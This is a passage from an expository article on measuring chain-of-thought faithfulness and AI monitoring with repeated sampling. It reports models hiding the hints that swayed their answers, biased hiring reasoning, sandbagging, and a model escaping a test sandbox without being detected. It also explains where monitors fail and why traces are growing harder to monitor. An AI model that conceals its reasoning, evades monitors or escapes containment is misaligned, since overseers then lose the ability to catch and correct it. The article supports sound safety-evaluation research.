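π(i) × e^Δ for the suggested answer, and π(j) for every other answer j.

Here Δ, the shift in log-odds, is the sum of a part that depends on who gave the hint and a part that depends on the question and the suggested answer. The professor had the most influence, and the friend and the dog had almost equal influence. When a model followed the dog on a question, it usually followed the friend on that question too, with correlations of 0.78 to 0.89.

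Two of the models also followed hints that carried no information. On questions with four options, a source that is right 25% of the time is no better than a guess, but hints from a source described that way still made the models substantially more likely to give the suggested answer, as did hints from a source described as never right. One model wrote "I must trust the Dog's intuition", which would pass the hint test, but only the rates can show how much the dog's hint affected the answer.

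### How many answers needed the hint?

Suppose a hint raises the share of rollouts that answer B from 20% to 60%. Out of 100 rollouts with the hint, 60 will answer B on average. At most 20 of these would have answered B without the hint, so at least 40 of the 60, or two-thirds, would not have.

Tian and Pearl (2013), in *Probabilities of Causation*, give the general rule. The *probability of necessity*, PN, is the chance that an event would not have happened without a supposed cause, given that both the cause and the event occurred. If p₁ is the rate of B with the hint and p₀ is the rate without it, then

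max(0, p₁ − p₀) / p₁ ≤ PN ≤ min(p₁, 1 − p₀) / p₁.

In the example, the bounds are 0.67 and 1. They assume *exogeneity*, meaning that whatever determines which prompts contain the hint doesn't also affect the answer. This holds when researchers add the hint themselves. It may fail in logs of real conversations, because users may suggest answers more often for some kinds of questions.

The lower bound becomes the exact value if we also assume *monotonicity*, meaning that the hint never turns an answer of B into something else. This assumption would fail if the model sometimes treated the hint as suspect and checked its work more carefully. Zaman and Srivastava found a possible sign of this in Qwen3-32B. When they put the hint in a tag marked as metadata, the model's subsequent reasoning made the hinted answer less likely.

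We can't tell from the rates which of the 60 traces needed the hint. Sampling a rollout from the unhinted prompt doesn't settle it either, because that rollout uses different random draws. This limits any verdict on a single trace. Suppose 15 of the 60 traces mention the hint, so the usual score is 25% faithful. Up to 20 of the other 45 would have reached B anyway, so the number that needed the hint and left it out is between 25 and 45, or 42% to 75% of the 60. This range counts a hint as an influence only if the trace needed it to reach B, but a hint may also shorten the checking in a rollout that would have reached B without it.

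The bounds also depend heavily on the starting rate. In the example, the hint multiplies the odds of B by six, from 1:4 to 3:2. If it did the same on other questions, as Guo and colleagues' average pattern suggests, the results would be:

| Rate of B without the hint | Rate with the hint | Share of B answers that needed the hint |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 24% | at least 79% |
| 20% | 60% | at least 67% |
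| 50% | 86% | 42% to 58% |
| 80% | 96% | 17% to 21% |

A trace that omits the hint is therefore much stronger evidence of unfaithfulness in the top row than in the bottom row, although the hint is equally strong in both. Tian and Pearl note that courts have often required a cause to at least double a risk before holding someone responsible for a harm. By that standard, an investigator could attribute an answer of B to the hint only in the top two rows.

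### How often the model mentions the hint

Whether a model mentions a hint also varies from one rollout to the next. Zaman and Srivastava ran the usual test with greedy decoding on three small models, and at least 80% of the traces counted as unfaithful. They then sampled 128 rollouts per question and calculated *faithful@k*, the chance that at least one of k traces that reach the hinted answer also mentions the hint. For a Gemma model with the professor's hint, faithful@k was close to 90% at k = 16. For the other two models it stayed below 50%, and with two less conspicuous kinds of hints it barely rose.

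They conclude that many traces are incomplete rather than unfaithful. In their view, a written account has to compress the model's computation and can leave out the hint. They take the rise with k as evidence for this. But the chance of at least one mention can't fall as k grows, whatever the reason for the omissions. If each trace had an independent 10% chance of mentioning the hint, faithful@16 would be 81%. If the chance were 0.1%, faithful@16 would be under 2% and the curve would look flat. Different rates of mention could therefore explain all the curves.

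Zaman and Srivastava also used another language model to detect the mentions, and only 36% of those it reported were real. False mentions add up over 16 traces just as real ones do.

The study shows that a greedy trace can't establish whether a model ever mentions a hint. But a person who relies on a trace usually has only one, so the share of traces that mention the hint matters more than whether at least one of 16 does.

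### Moving hinted reasoning to a prompt without the hint

The rates show how much a hint matters but not how it affects the reasoning. Macar and colleagues studied this using *transplant resampling*. They asked a 14-billion-parameter DeepSeek model general-knowledge and academic questions, each 100 times with a professor's hint towards a wrong answer and 100 times without. They kept 40 questions on which the hint raised the rate of the wrong answer by more than ten percentage points. For each, they hand-picked one trace that reached the hinted answer without mentioning the hint.

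They then cut each trace after every sentence. At each cut, they gave the model the same question without the hint, followed by the trace up to that point, and had it continue 100 times. If the hint had influenced the reasoning before the cut, the model should choose the hinted answer more often.

The hint did affect the reasoning, but the effect was subtle. The unhinted model didn't immediately reject the transplanted reasoning. The share of rollouts that gave the hinted answer usually rose gradually through the trace, without a jump at any one sentence. Across all the traces, the word "Wait", with which these models often begin to reconsider, appeared 30% less often when the prompt contained the hint.

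Macar and colleagues call this *nudged reasoning*. A model makes many small choices as it writes, such as which fact to recall or whether to check a step, and the hint slightly changes the odds of each. *Unfaithful chain of thought as nudged reasoning*, a 2025 post about the research, gives the example of a supporting sentence whose probability rises from 5% to 10%. The post also suggests that models leave hints out because training rewards text that helps them reach an answer, and repeating a hint already in the prompt rarely helps.

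The gradual rise is weaker evidence than it seems, because the researchers chose traces that ended in the hinted answer. The more of such a trace the model receives, the more likely it is to reach the same answer, whether or not a hint influenced the trace. Isolating the hint's effect would require comparing these traces with unhinted ones that ended in the same wrong answer.

A small replication, *Unfaithful CoT transfers across model families, and resistance isn't reasoning*, includes a related control in which two smaller models received the 14-billion-parameter model's traces. One of the smaller models, like the larger one, had learned from DeepSeek R1's outputs, and the other came from the separate Qwen3 family. In one condition the traces were hinted and led to a wrong answer, and in the other they were unhinted and led to the correct answer. The table shows how often each model gave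 the answer that the trace led to.

| Model | Transplanted trace | With none of the trace | With all of it |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek, 1.5 billion parameters | Hinted, wrong | 30% | 93% |
| DeepSeek, 1.5 billion parameters | Unhinted, correct | 33% | 91% |
| Qwen3, 1.7 billion parameters | Hinted, wrong | 30% | 77% |
| Qwen3, 1.7 billion parameters | Unhinted, correct | 36% | 84% |

The models followed unhinted reasoning about as readily as hinted reasoning, so a transplant mostly measures how persuasive a trace is. The Qwen3 model resisted the hinted traces on some questions, but it also resisted correct traces on others. In both cases it tended to keep the answer it already favoured, so it wasn't resisting because it detected a bias. The original study's 47 candidate problems contained only 38 different questions, so its results rest on fewer independent cases than they appear to.

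The better evidence for nudging comes from comparing many hinted and unhinted rollouts, including the drop in uses of "Wait". This comparison doesn't depend on choosing traces by their outcome.

### A bias that no single trace reveals

In their job application study, Macar and colleagues examined an influence that models almost never mention. Qwen3-8B had to decide whether to interview a candidate for a mid-level IT job. Only the name on the résumé changed, suggesting a Black or white man or woman. The researchers used 500 traces for each version to estimate how much each kind of sentence changed the chance of an interview.

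Sentences that called the candidate overqualified strongly reduced the chance of an interview, as did some that mentioned skills unrelated to the job, such as speaking both English and Spanish. Black women and white men had the largest gap in interview rates. Differences in how often each kind of sentence appeared for these two groups correlated with the sentences' effects (r = 0.25), in the direction that would produce that gap.

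A reader could have found this bias only by comparing many traces. "That prior role is more senior" is a reasonable remark about a résumé, and the model may really have rejected the candidate for that reason. The unfairness is that the model makes the remark more often about one group than about another. Every reason stated in a trace can therefore be a real reason for the decision, even when the traces leave out another influence on it.

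The researchers also estimated how much of the bias the written reasoning could account for, using a regression to predict each decision from the candidate's group and which of 16 kinds of sentences appeared. On average, the sentences accounted for 77.5% of the difference between the groups, and the result was statistically significant for five of the eight résumés. This figure needs caution because it comes from correlations in finished traces, without any resampling. If some of the 16 kinds came close to announcing the decision, they would absorb much of the difference without explaining it. The correlation of 0.25 is also modest, as the sentences' effects account for only about 6% of the variation in how their frequency differs between the groups.

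### Rationalisation or nudged reasoning?

Another explanation for unfaithful traces is that the model settles on an answer first and then writes a justification. Arcuschin and colleagues call this *implicit post-hoc rationalisation* and looked for it in ordinary questions without hints. They asked 15 models 4,834 pairs of opposite questions, such as whether X is south of Y and whether Y is south of X, with ten rollouts per question. The correct answer is yes to one question in each pair and no to the other.

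A pair of reversed questions counted as unfaithful if the model was at least 50 percentage points more accurate on one than on the other, and if its errors matched a general tendency to answer yes or no to questions of that type. The rate of unfaithful pairs ranged from 0.04% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet with reasoning turned on to 13.5% for GPT-4o-mini, a small model without reasoning. In one example, Gemini 2.5 Flash was asked whether a river in India is south of a salt flat in Argentina, and it answered no in 198 of 200 rollouts, often by comparing hemispheres. When asked whether the salt flat is south of the river, it also answered no in 126 of 200 rollouts, in some cases on the grounds that "south of" means little between continents.

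Arcuschin and colleagues define unfaithfulness for a pair of questions and measure it over 20 rollouts, because each trace can look sensible on its own. They acknowledge that the order of the names might simply change which facts the model recalls, which would be closer to nudged reasoning than to rationalisation. They counter that in a median of 18% of unfaithful pairs, the model changed its argument while citing the same facts. But in about half of the pairs, only the facts changed.

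Evidence from inside the models is similarly ambiguous. In *Catching rationalization in the act*, Mirtaheri and Belkin (2026) trained probes on three small models to predict, before the model had written anything, whether a hint would change its answer. The probes did about as well as a language model that read the whole trace. This suggests that the model had already decided, but a probe would also succeed if it detected only that the model was easily swayed on that question. Guo and colleagues found that how easily a model is swayed is a fairly stable feature of the question and the suggested answer. Mirtaheri and Belkin took each label from one greedy answer with the hint and one without, so they couldn't test whether the same prompt sometimes led to a different answer.

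Resampling from successive points in the trace, with the hint left in the prompt, can help separate the two explanations. If the answer is fixed before the trace begins, nearly all rollouts from the beginning should give the same answer. If the hint nudges the model, the answers should vary at first and converge as the trace goes on. When the hint raises B to 60%, as in the example, B can't be fixed before the trace begins, because 40% of rollouts end in other answers. The answer might still be fixed in the first few sentences and justified afterwards. Transplant resampling can't test this, because it removes the hint.

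Researchers could also try the opposite transplant, keeping the hint but replacing the trace with one that the model wrote without it. If the model had only been rationalising, it should still choose the hinted answer, but if the hint worked through the reasoning, its effect should largely disappear. Zaman and Srivastava measured the effect that remains after this swap, called the hint's *direct effect*. It was generally the larger part of the total effect for the metadata hint, which labels an option as correct. For a subtler hint, in which black squares marked the correct answers to example questions, most of the effect went through the trace. With the professor's hint, the two parts were often similar in size. These results suggest that both explanations are right for some hints.

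The difficulty of the question matters too. *Reasoning Theater* (2026) tested whether probes and forced answers could predict a model's final answer earlier than a reader of the trace could. On easier questions, the probes could predict it almost from the start, long before the reader could. On harder ones, the probes and the reader became more accurate together, which suggests that the model was still working out its answer. Macar and colleagues selected questions on which the model's answers varied, so they may have found nudging partly because they left out questions on which the model decides at once.

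A more direct test is to change the supposed decision inside the model and see whether the reasoning changes to match. *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* (2026) did this mainly with models that had no special training in reasoning. The researchers tried one reasoning model and had some success predicting its final answer but little success changing it. The model may not have committed to an answer, or the method may have been too weak to change the answer.

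### Right answers with invalid reasoning

Whether one trace is a valid argument for its answer is easier to settle, because a reader can check its steps without knowing what the model would have done otherwise. In *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces*, Puduppully, Iyer and colleagues (2026) automated this check. They trained small models, about the size of GPT-2 from 2019, on artificial arithmetic problems, so that a program could check each step against the exact quantities it should use. Every training trace was valid, and no problem needed more than 15 operations.

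The share of the models' correct answers that came with an invalid trace rose from 0.5% on problems with 15 operations to 31.6% (750 of 2,376) on problems with 23. Just over half of these invalid traces contained no error in form or arithmetic. They usually used the wrong quantity at some step, which a reader could notice only by comparing the trace with the problem. Some of the correct answers were probably luck, because always answering zero would be right about 15% of the time.

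An invalid trace can still be faithful. If a model really did use the wrong quantity and happened to reach the right number, the trace records its mistake accurately. Puduppully and colleagues say they didn't measure faithfulness. They also used greedy decoding, so they checked only one trace per problem and couldn't tell whether the model usually made the same mistake.

Arcuschin and colleagues did check this for a different kind of invalid reasoning. They looked for shortcuts in correct answers to university competition problems, where the model skipped a proof without acknowledging it. In one case, Claude 3.7 Sonnet tried a single example, claimed a "careful examination of the constraints", and stated a general result. When the researchers generated new rollouts for problems with confirmed shortcuts, 65% of the rollouts contained a shortcut, compared with 18.8% across all problems. They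 could find the gap in the proof from one trace, but they needed repeated sampling to show that the model tended to leave such gaps on particular problems.

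## Monitoring one run as it happens

A company that runs an AI agent may have only seconds to decide whether the agent's next action is safe. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) reports that developers now commonly give this job to a *monitor*, a second language model that reads the agent's trace, its actions or both. The monitor has to judge the current rollout, because that rollout could delete a customer's files. But testing whether the monitor works requires many rollouts, since one correct alert could be luck and one missed deletion could be the only miss in a thousand.

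A trace can be incomplete and still good enough for a monitor. Guan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations*, give the example of a model that does a long multiplication without writing down that 2 × 2 = 4. The trace isn't fully faithful, but a monitor that knows this fact can follow the working. They therefore measure *monitorability*, which is how well a monitor can predict a chosen property of a model's behaviour, such as whether it cheated. The result depends on the monitor as well as the model.

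### False alarms when misbehaviour is rare

A monitor's *true positive rate* (TPR) is the share of harmful rollouts on which it raises an alert. Its *false positive rate* (FPR) is the share of harmless rollouts on which it does so. The chance that a given alert is right also depends on the *base rate* π, the share of all rollouts that are harmful. By Bayes' theorem,

P(harmful | alert) = π × TPR / (π × TPR + (1 − π) × FPR).

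Suppose a monitor has a true positive rate of 90% and a false positive rate of 1%, and a company uses it on 100,000 rollouts.

| Harmful rollouts | Correct alerts | False alarms | Share of alerts that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 9,000 | 900 | 91% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 90 | 999 | 8.3% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 9 | 1,000 | 0.9% |

The monitor is equally good in every row. In the middle row, staff who check the alerts will find about eleven false alarms for each real case. For half the alerts to be right, the false positive rate would have to fall to about 0.09%.

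The monitor also misses ten harmful rollouts in the middle row, among the 98,911 that raise no alert. A rollout without an alert therefore has about a one in 10,000 chance of being harmful, a tenth of the chance for rollouts overall, but the company can't tell which ten are harmful.

A company can measure the false positive rate fairly easily. If 3,000 harmless rollouts produce no false alarm, the rate is below 0.1% with 95% confidence. The true positive rate is harder to measure because harmful rollouts are rare. If one in 1,000 is harmful, a company would have to search about 100,000 rollouts to find 100 harmful ones, and it couldn't rely on the monitor it was testing to find them. If the monitor caught 90 of the 100, the 95% confidence interval for its true positive rate would still run from about 83% to 94%.

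AISI faced this problem with the monitor it used to find cheating in its tests. It revised the monitor several times to reduce false alarms, then estimated how many cases it missed using examples that staff had found by hand. Cheating that people notice may be easier for a monitor to detect, so such an estimate can understate the number of missed cases. AISI treats its counts of cheating as lower bounds.

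### Scoring a monitor

In July 2025, Korbak and colleagues at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and other organisations asked developers to test how well monitors catch misbehaving agents and to publish the results with each new model. They considered traces useful but fragile evidence, and warned that a harmless-looking trace is not strong evidence of safety if the model can do the harmful reasoning without writing it down. They added that a monitor's usefulness depends on more than its accuracy, since a false alarm matters less when the model can easily try again.

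That December, OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) introduced 13 evaluations covering 24 test environments. They are of three kinds:

- *Intervention* evaluations change something in the prompt, for example by adding a hint, and ask whether a monitor can tell that the change influenced the answer.
- *Process* evaluations use problems with few possible solutions and ask whether a monitor can tell which steps the model took.
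- *Outcome-property* evaluations ask whether a monitor can predict something about the output, such as whether the model cheated on a coding task.

Bürger and colleagues also suggest sorting evaluations by how much the model needs its trace to do the task. They think researchers have only begun to explore the combinations.

OpenAI's main score, g-mean², is TPR × (1 − FPR). It is zero for a monitor that flags every rollout and for one that flags none. The monitor in the table above scores 0.9 × 0.99 = 0.891 in all three rows, so a company can't work out from a high score alone how many of its alerts will be false.

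Another difficulty with intervention evaluations is that nobody knows the right verdict on a single rollout. In the earlier example of a hint towards answer B, at least two-thirds of the B answers depended on the hint. OpenAI's scoring therefore gives a monitor a full true positive rate if it reports the hint's influence in at least two-thirds of those rollouts, whichever ones they are, so a full score doesn't show whether any particular verdict was correct.

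Small samples can also produce a false trend. Guan and colleagues sample each problem 30 times with the change to the prompt and 30 times without it. They originally kept every problem on which the behaviour was more common with the change. But if a change has no effect, chance will make the behaviour look more common about half the time. In a test of *sandbagging*, which means deliberately doing badly, monitorability seemed to drop late in a training run because the model had largely stopped sandbagging and the monitor's score fell when it didn't detect sandbagging that wasn't there.

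They now use 18 of the 30 rollouts in each condition to select problems with a clear effect and the other 12 to calculate the score. If fewer than 10% of the problems qualify, they report nothing, which removes the late part of that training run. The selection also makes the test less sensitive to weak influences. A problem where the hint raises an answer's frequency from 20% to 60% would qualify about three-quarters of the time, but one where the frequency rises from 20% to 30% would qualify only about one time in ten.

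### Traces are becoming harder to monitor

OpenAI reported in December 2025 that most leading reasoning models were "fairly monitorable, though not perfectly so". In almost every test, a monitor that read the trace did much better than one that saw only actions and answers, and models that reasoned for longer were easier to monitor. The clearest exception was a test with very low monitorability, in which a suggestion in the prompt pushed the model towards a wrong moral judgement.

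OpenAI also found that a smaller model reasoning for longer could nearly match a larger model's ability and be easier to monitor. It called the extra computation and the small loss of ability a "monitorability tax". Reinforcement learning had little effect on monitorability, but OpenAI examined only two large training runs and trained each size of model only once.

Traces help monitors more with some models than with others. In METR's *Early work on monitorability evaluations* (2026), access to traces raised monitors' detection rate by more than 50 percentage points when GPT-5 was secretly doing a second task. The gain was much smaller for Claude Sonnet 4.5. METR had only summaries of Claude's reasoning, which may have left out useful evidence. Monitors also caught Claude very often without the traces, which left less room for improvement.

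Other studies measure abilities that could make monitoring harder. OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that's good*, from March 2026, tested *controllability*, a model's ability to follow instructions about its own trace, such as instructions to write only in lower case or avoid certain words. OpenAI gave 13 models more than 13,000 tasks, each combining a benchmark problem with one such instruction. The models complied in 0.1% to 15.4% of traces. OpenAI concluded that models probably couldn't yet hide much from a monitor on purpose.

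The figure for GPT-6 Astra was much higher, according to an OpenAI test report quoted in the LessWrong post *Astra is hard to monitor*. Among traces of 750 to 1,250 tokens, GPT-5.5 Thinking complied with 1.7% of instructions, GPT-5.6 Sol with 16.1% and Astra with 60.9%. Comparing traces of similar length makes sense because controllability falls as models reason for longer. But Astra needs fewer tokens for the same work, so its 1,000-token traces may come from harder problems, and the post argues that the comparison understates the increase.

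OpenAI also found a "substantial decrease" in Astra's monitorability compared with earlier models, according to The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model*. Even a monitor that saw both traces and actions did worse with Astra than with GPT-5.6 Sol at most output lengths. OpenAI's *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra* says the company's evidence of Astra escaping detection comes largely from tests that instructed it to do so. Such tests measure whether Astra can evade detection but not how often it does so in ordinary use.

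It is unclear how well controllability predicts monitorability. *The First Few Tokens Matter* (2026) compared the two across 12 models, using six of OpenAI's evaluations, and found that the relationship depended on both the instruction and the evaluation. With only 12 models, a rank correlation must be at least about 0.59 to be statistically significant, so the study could easily have missed a moderate relationship.

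Pachocki and colleagues looked for the causes in how developers build models. They linked better text prediction to better unwritten reasoning, and found that some changes to a model's architecture also improved it. Reinforcement learning and training on text written by other models could raise controllability. In OpenAI's March study, by contrast, reinforcement learning had cut a small open model's controllability more than tenfold, so the effect probably depends on the model or the training. Pachocki and colleagues call unwritten reasoning and controllability imperfect proxies, but expect traces to become less useful to monitors as models become more capable. *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* (draganover, 2026) collects further evidence on text prediction and reaches the same conclusion.

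AISI reported a similar trend in December 2026. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) describes several of the properties that make models monitorable as weakening, some of them faster than Taylor and colleagues expected. In one test, AISI asked models to break out of a simulated *sandbox*, a closed environment that limits what an agent can reach, while a monitor watched their actions but not their traces. According to 凤凰网科技, Claude Mythos 5.2 escaped the weakest sandbox without an alert in 45% of its attempts, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. The monitor caught nearly all the escapes that required the most complex actions.

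The 45% excludes the 64% of rollouts in which the model refused to try, so when asked to escape, the model did so undetected in about 16% of all rollouts. The 45% is the better guide to a model that is trying to escape. Neither figure is the monitor's miss rate, because some of the other 55% of attempts may have failed without raising an alert. AISI tested a pre-release version with its safeguards switched off, so customers may see different rates.

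The decline may be partly reversible. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (Bakker and Anwar, 2026) describes an extra training stage that rewards a model for writing traces that carry information about its output. This stage improved monitorability in all three models whose traces earlier training had made harder to monitor. The reward doesn't use a monitor, so the model is less likely to simply learn to score well with one. It is not yet known whether the method works as well on the largest models.

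A lower score may mean that the trace omits the relevant reasoning or that the monitor fails to understand it, and the score alone doesn't show which. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) breaks monitoring into a chain of five conditions, each with its own indicator, and looks for the earliest condition that fails. One possible indicator comes from *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2025), which uses a language model to score traces for readability and completeness.

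### What more rollouts can add

If a live rollout raises no alert but the company is still worried, it could run the same prompt again. For the prompt in the worked example, where 25.8% of rollouts end in harm, a hundred new rollouts would include about 26 harmful ones, so the company would learn that the prompt is risky.

That changes how it should treat the live rollout. With the monitor described above, a rollout without an alert has about a one in 10,000 chance of being harmful when the base rate is one in 1,000. For this prompt the chance is

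0.258 × 0.10 / (0.258 × 0.10 + 0.742 × 0.99) ≈ 3.4%.

The company now has a good reason to inspect the live rollout more closely, but it still doesn't know whether that rollout is harmful.

A hundred harmless rollouts of the same prompt would not show that the original run was harmless either. They would show that the prompt's rate of harm is probably below 3%, but they use different random draws and can't reveal what the original trace left out. Even that estimate may be wrong, because it depends on detecting harm in the rollouts. Staff can count visible harm, such as a deleted file, but they may have to rely on the same monitor for the rest, and a monitor that always misses a certain kind of harm will miss it in all hundred rollouts.

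OpenAI researchers tried leaving the original prompt, trace and answer in place and asking the model a follow-up question, such as "Did you do something sketchy?" A monitor then read the new reasoning as well as the original. Averaged over four models, this generally improved monitorability, especially when the original reasoning was short, and asking repeatedly helped further. The model's reasoning about the question was more useful to the monitor than its reply. OpenAI calls the results preliminary. The new reasoning is also a fresh sample, and it may be a guess about the earlier rollout.

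A bias spread over many sentences is especially hard to find in one trace, because there may be no single sentence to flag. In the nudged reasoning described above, a hint might raise the chance of a supporting sentence from 5% to 10%. Suppose a trace has 20 independent places where such a sentence could appear. On average, an unbiased trace will contain one of these sentences and a biased trace will contain two. A monitor that flags traces with three or more would catch 32% of the biased traces and wrongly flag 8% of the unbiased ones.

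Over 100 traces, the expected totals are 100 and 200, with standard deviations of about 10 and 13, so the two cases are easy to tell apart. An auditor could therefore be almost certain that a model was biased but unable to identify which decisions the bias had changed.

### Labelling the trace and the action at every turn

An agent works in turns, each consisting of some reasoning followed by an action or a message. A single label for the whole rollout doesn't show when the first sign of trouble appeared or whether it was in the trace or the action. Labeling the trace and the action separately at every turn preserves this information and gives four possible results per turn.

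| | Harmless action | Harmful action |
|---|---|---|
| No sign of harm in the trace | Ordinary turn, or harm that neither label detects | Only the action gives evidence |
| Sign of harm in the trace | Early warning, or an idea the model rejected | Both give evidence |

Suppose an agent's trace mentions deleting a database at turn 3 and the agent deletes it at turn 7. Labels for each turn would show that a monitor reading the trace could have raised an alert four turns before the deletion, while a single label for the whole rollout would record only that the rollout was harmful.

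The grid also shows how far two kinds of monitoring overlap. OpenAI's tests of Astra compared monitors that read only the trace, only the actions, or both. If a trace monitor catches 80 of 100 harmful rollouts and an action monitor catches 70, together they could catch anywhere from 80 to 100, or 94 on average if their misses were independent. But harm that a model never writes about may also be hard to see in its actions, which would lower the combined figure. Finding that figure requires comparing the two monitors' labels rollout by rollout, because it can't be calculated from their separate error rates.

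Labelling every turn creates more chances for a false alarm. If a monitor has a 1% false positive rate per turn, and its errors are independent, a harmless rollout of 50 turns has a 39% chance of at least one false alarm. If the monitor labels the trace and the action separately at each turn, with the same error rate for each label, the chance rises to 63%. A false positive rate is therefore hard to interpret without knowing whether it applies to each turn or to the whole rollout.

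### Cost, delay and offline use

Reading rollouts is much cheaper than repeating them. Checking 100,000 rollouts would cost about £33,000 at the 33 pence per transcript that AISI paid for its automated reader. Repeating each one 100 times would add ten million rollouts. If the company repeated only those that raised an alert, it would need 108,900 new rollouts based on the middle row of the first table, which would roughly double its computing.

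Resampling also takes time. A company with enough processors can generate the new rollouts in parallel, but it still has to wait for them to finish, which may take hours for an agent's task. Each rollout needs its own copy of the files and services the agent uses, or a hundred rollouts could each send real emails.

Delay matters less when staff review finished rollouts. They can ask follow-up questions about selected cases, resample suspicious prompts, and compare large groups of traces for biases that a live monitor can't detect. They can also read a random sample of rollouts that raised no alert, to estimate how much harm the monitor misses. In the middle row of the first table, only about one such rollout in 10,000 is harmful, so staff would have to read about 30,000 to have a 95% chance of finding a harmful one.

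## Measuring how often a model misbehaves

If an agent deletes a protected file in 9 of 43 rollouts, the observed share is 21%, but another 43 rollouts would probably give a different figure. The misbehaviour rate is the share the agent would reach over an unlimited number of rollouts with the same settings and mix of prompts, and a sample only narrows down what that rate is.

If k of n independent rollouts are bad and p̂ = k/n, a standard 95% confidence interval for the true rate is

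(p̂ + z²/2n ± z√(p̂(1 − p̂)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n), with z = 1.96.

For 9 out of 43, the interval runs from about 11% to 35%, so the agent might delete a protected file once in nine rollouts or once in three. Estimating the rate to within five percentage points would take about 250 rollouts. Estimating it to within one point would take about 6,400, because the interval's width is inversely proportional to the square root of the sample size.

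A sample with no bad rollouts also leaves a range of possible rates of misbehavior. After 297 harmless rollouts, the 95% upper limit on the rate is about 1%, so a company that then ran the agent a million times could still face about 10,000 bad rollouts. To bring the limit down to one in a million, it would need about three million harmless rollouts in a row.

These calculations assume that each rollout is drawn independently from the prompts and settings the company cares about. Real evaluations seldom meet that condition, often mainly because of how the prompts were chosen.

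### More prompts, or more rollouts of each?

An evaluator who can afford 1,000 rollouts could run 1,000 prompts once each or ten prompts 100 times each. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, separates the two sources of error. Let x be the elicitation probability of a prompt. If the evaluator picks n prompts at random and runs each K times, the variance of the estimated rate is

Var(x)/n + E[x(1 − x)]/(nK).

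Var(x) measures how much prompts differ in risk, and E[x(1 − x)] is the average randomness between rollouts of the same prompt. Raising K reduces only the error due to that randomness. If the evaluator happened to pick unusually safe prompts, running them again won't correct the resulting underestimate.

In the earlier mix of prompts, one prompt in ten leads to harm 25.8% of the time and the rest never do, so the overall misbehaviour rate is 2.58%. The table shows the standard error for three ways of allocating 1,000 rollouts to this mix.

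| Prompts | Rollouts of each | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 100 | 2.5 points |
| 100 | 10 | 0.9 points |
| 1,000 | 1 | 0.5 points |

An evaluator who treated all 1,000 rollouts as independent would report about 0.5 points in every row. With ten prompts, that figure would be five times too small. There is also a 35% chance that none of the ten prompts is risky, in which case the evaluator would see 1,000 harmless rollouts and report an upper limit of 0.3%, about a ninth of the true rate.

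The remedy is to treat each prompt's average as one observation or to use *clustered standard errors*, which account for related results. On a reading test where many questions shared a passage, Miller found that clustering tripled the standard error. The software library *evalci* (2026) applies the same decades-old statistics to repeated samples of one question.

If new prompts take no work to write, running each one once gives the most precise overall rate for a given number of rollouts. But good test scenarios can take a lot of work, and then repeating each one is worthwhile up to a point. In Miller's example, where elicitation probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, running each prompt twice cuts the variance by a third and running it four times cuts it by half, but no number of repeats can cut it by more than two-thirds.

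Miller also warns against lowering the temperature to reduce noise, because this changes what is being measured. When a single yes-or-no token decides the outcome, greedy decoding turns every elicitation probability below 50% into 0% and every one above 50% into 100%. If the probabilities were spread evenly between one-third and 1, the average would be 67% with sampling and 75% with greedy decoding.

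Sampling the same prompt repeatedly also helps show how risk is distributed across prompts, which an overall rate leaves out. A rate of 2.58% could mean that one prompt in ten is quite dangerous or that every prompt is slightly dangerous. To tell these apart, an evaluator has to estimate elicitation probabilities for individual prompts.

### Forecasting from a small test to a large deployment

A company may test a model on 1,000 queries and then use it to answer billions. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025) predicts failures that a small test would miss by using differences in elicitation probability, the chance that a given query produces a particular behavior. A query that produced only refusals in the test may still have a 1% chance of producing dangerous instructions, and the company can use that probability to help predict failures even if it has never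 seen one.

They forecast three quantities:

- *Worst-query risk* is the highest elicitation probability among n queries.
- *Behaviour frequency* is the share of queries whose elicitation probability exceeds a threshold, such as 50%.
- *Aggregate risk* is the chance of at least one bad output when the model answers each of n queries once. This is 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ), where pᵢ is the elicitation probability of query i.

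Aggregate risk can be high even when the risk from each query is low. If 100,000 queries each have a 0.003% chance of producing the behaviour, the chance of at least one case is 95%.

The forecasts depend on how the largest elicitation probabilities grow as the number of queries increases. Jones and colleagues convert each probability p into a score,

ψ = −ln(−ln p),

which rises with p. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maximums, suggests that for many distributions the highest scores follow a simple pattern. If S(ψ) is the share of queries with a score above ψ, then in the upper tail

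ln S(ψ) ≈ aψ + b,

where a is negative. The researchers fit this line to the ten highest scores in the test set. To forecast the worst of n queries, they set S(ψ) to 1/n, solve for ψ, and convert the result back into a probability. It follows that −ln p for the worst query falls as a power of n.

For example, suppose that −ln p for the worst query halves each time the number of queries grows tenfold. With invented figures:

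| Queries | −ln p for the worst query | Score ψ | Elicitation probability p |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 9.21 | −2.22 | 0.01% |
| 1,000 | 4.61 | −1.53 | 1% |
| 10,000 | 2.30 | −0.83 | 10% |
| 100,000 | 1.15 | −0.14 | 32% |

A company that had tested 1,000 queries would have seen nothing worse than a 1% chance of failure. It could extend the line to predict that a deployment with 100,000 queries would include a query that fails about a third of the time.

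Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. A language model wrote 100,000 queries for each substance, and four Claude models, including two base models, answered them. The researchers made forecasts from 100 to 1,000 of these queries and compared them with the results on 10,000 to 90,000 others. To save compute, most of the tests used the probability that the model would give one particular harmful sentence, which takes a single pass through the model to calculate.

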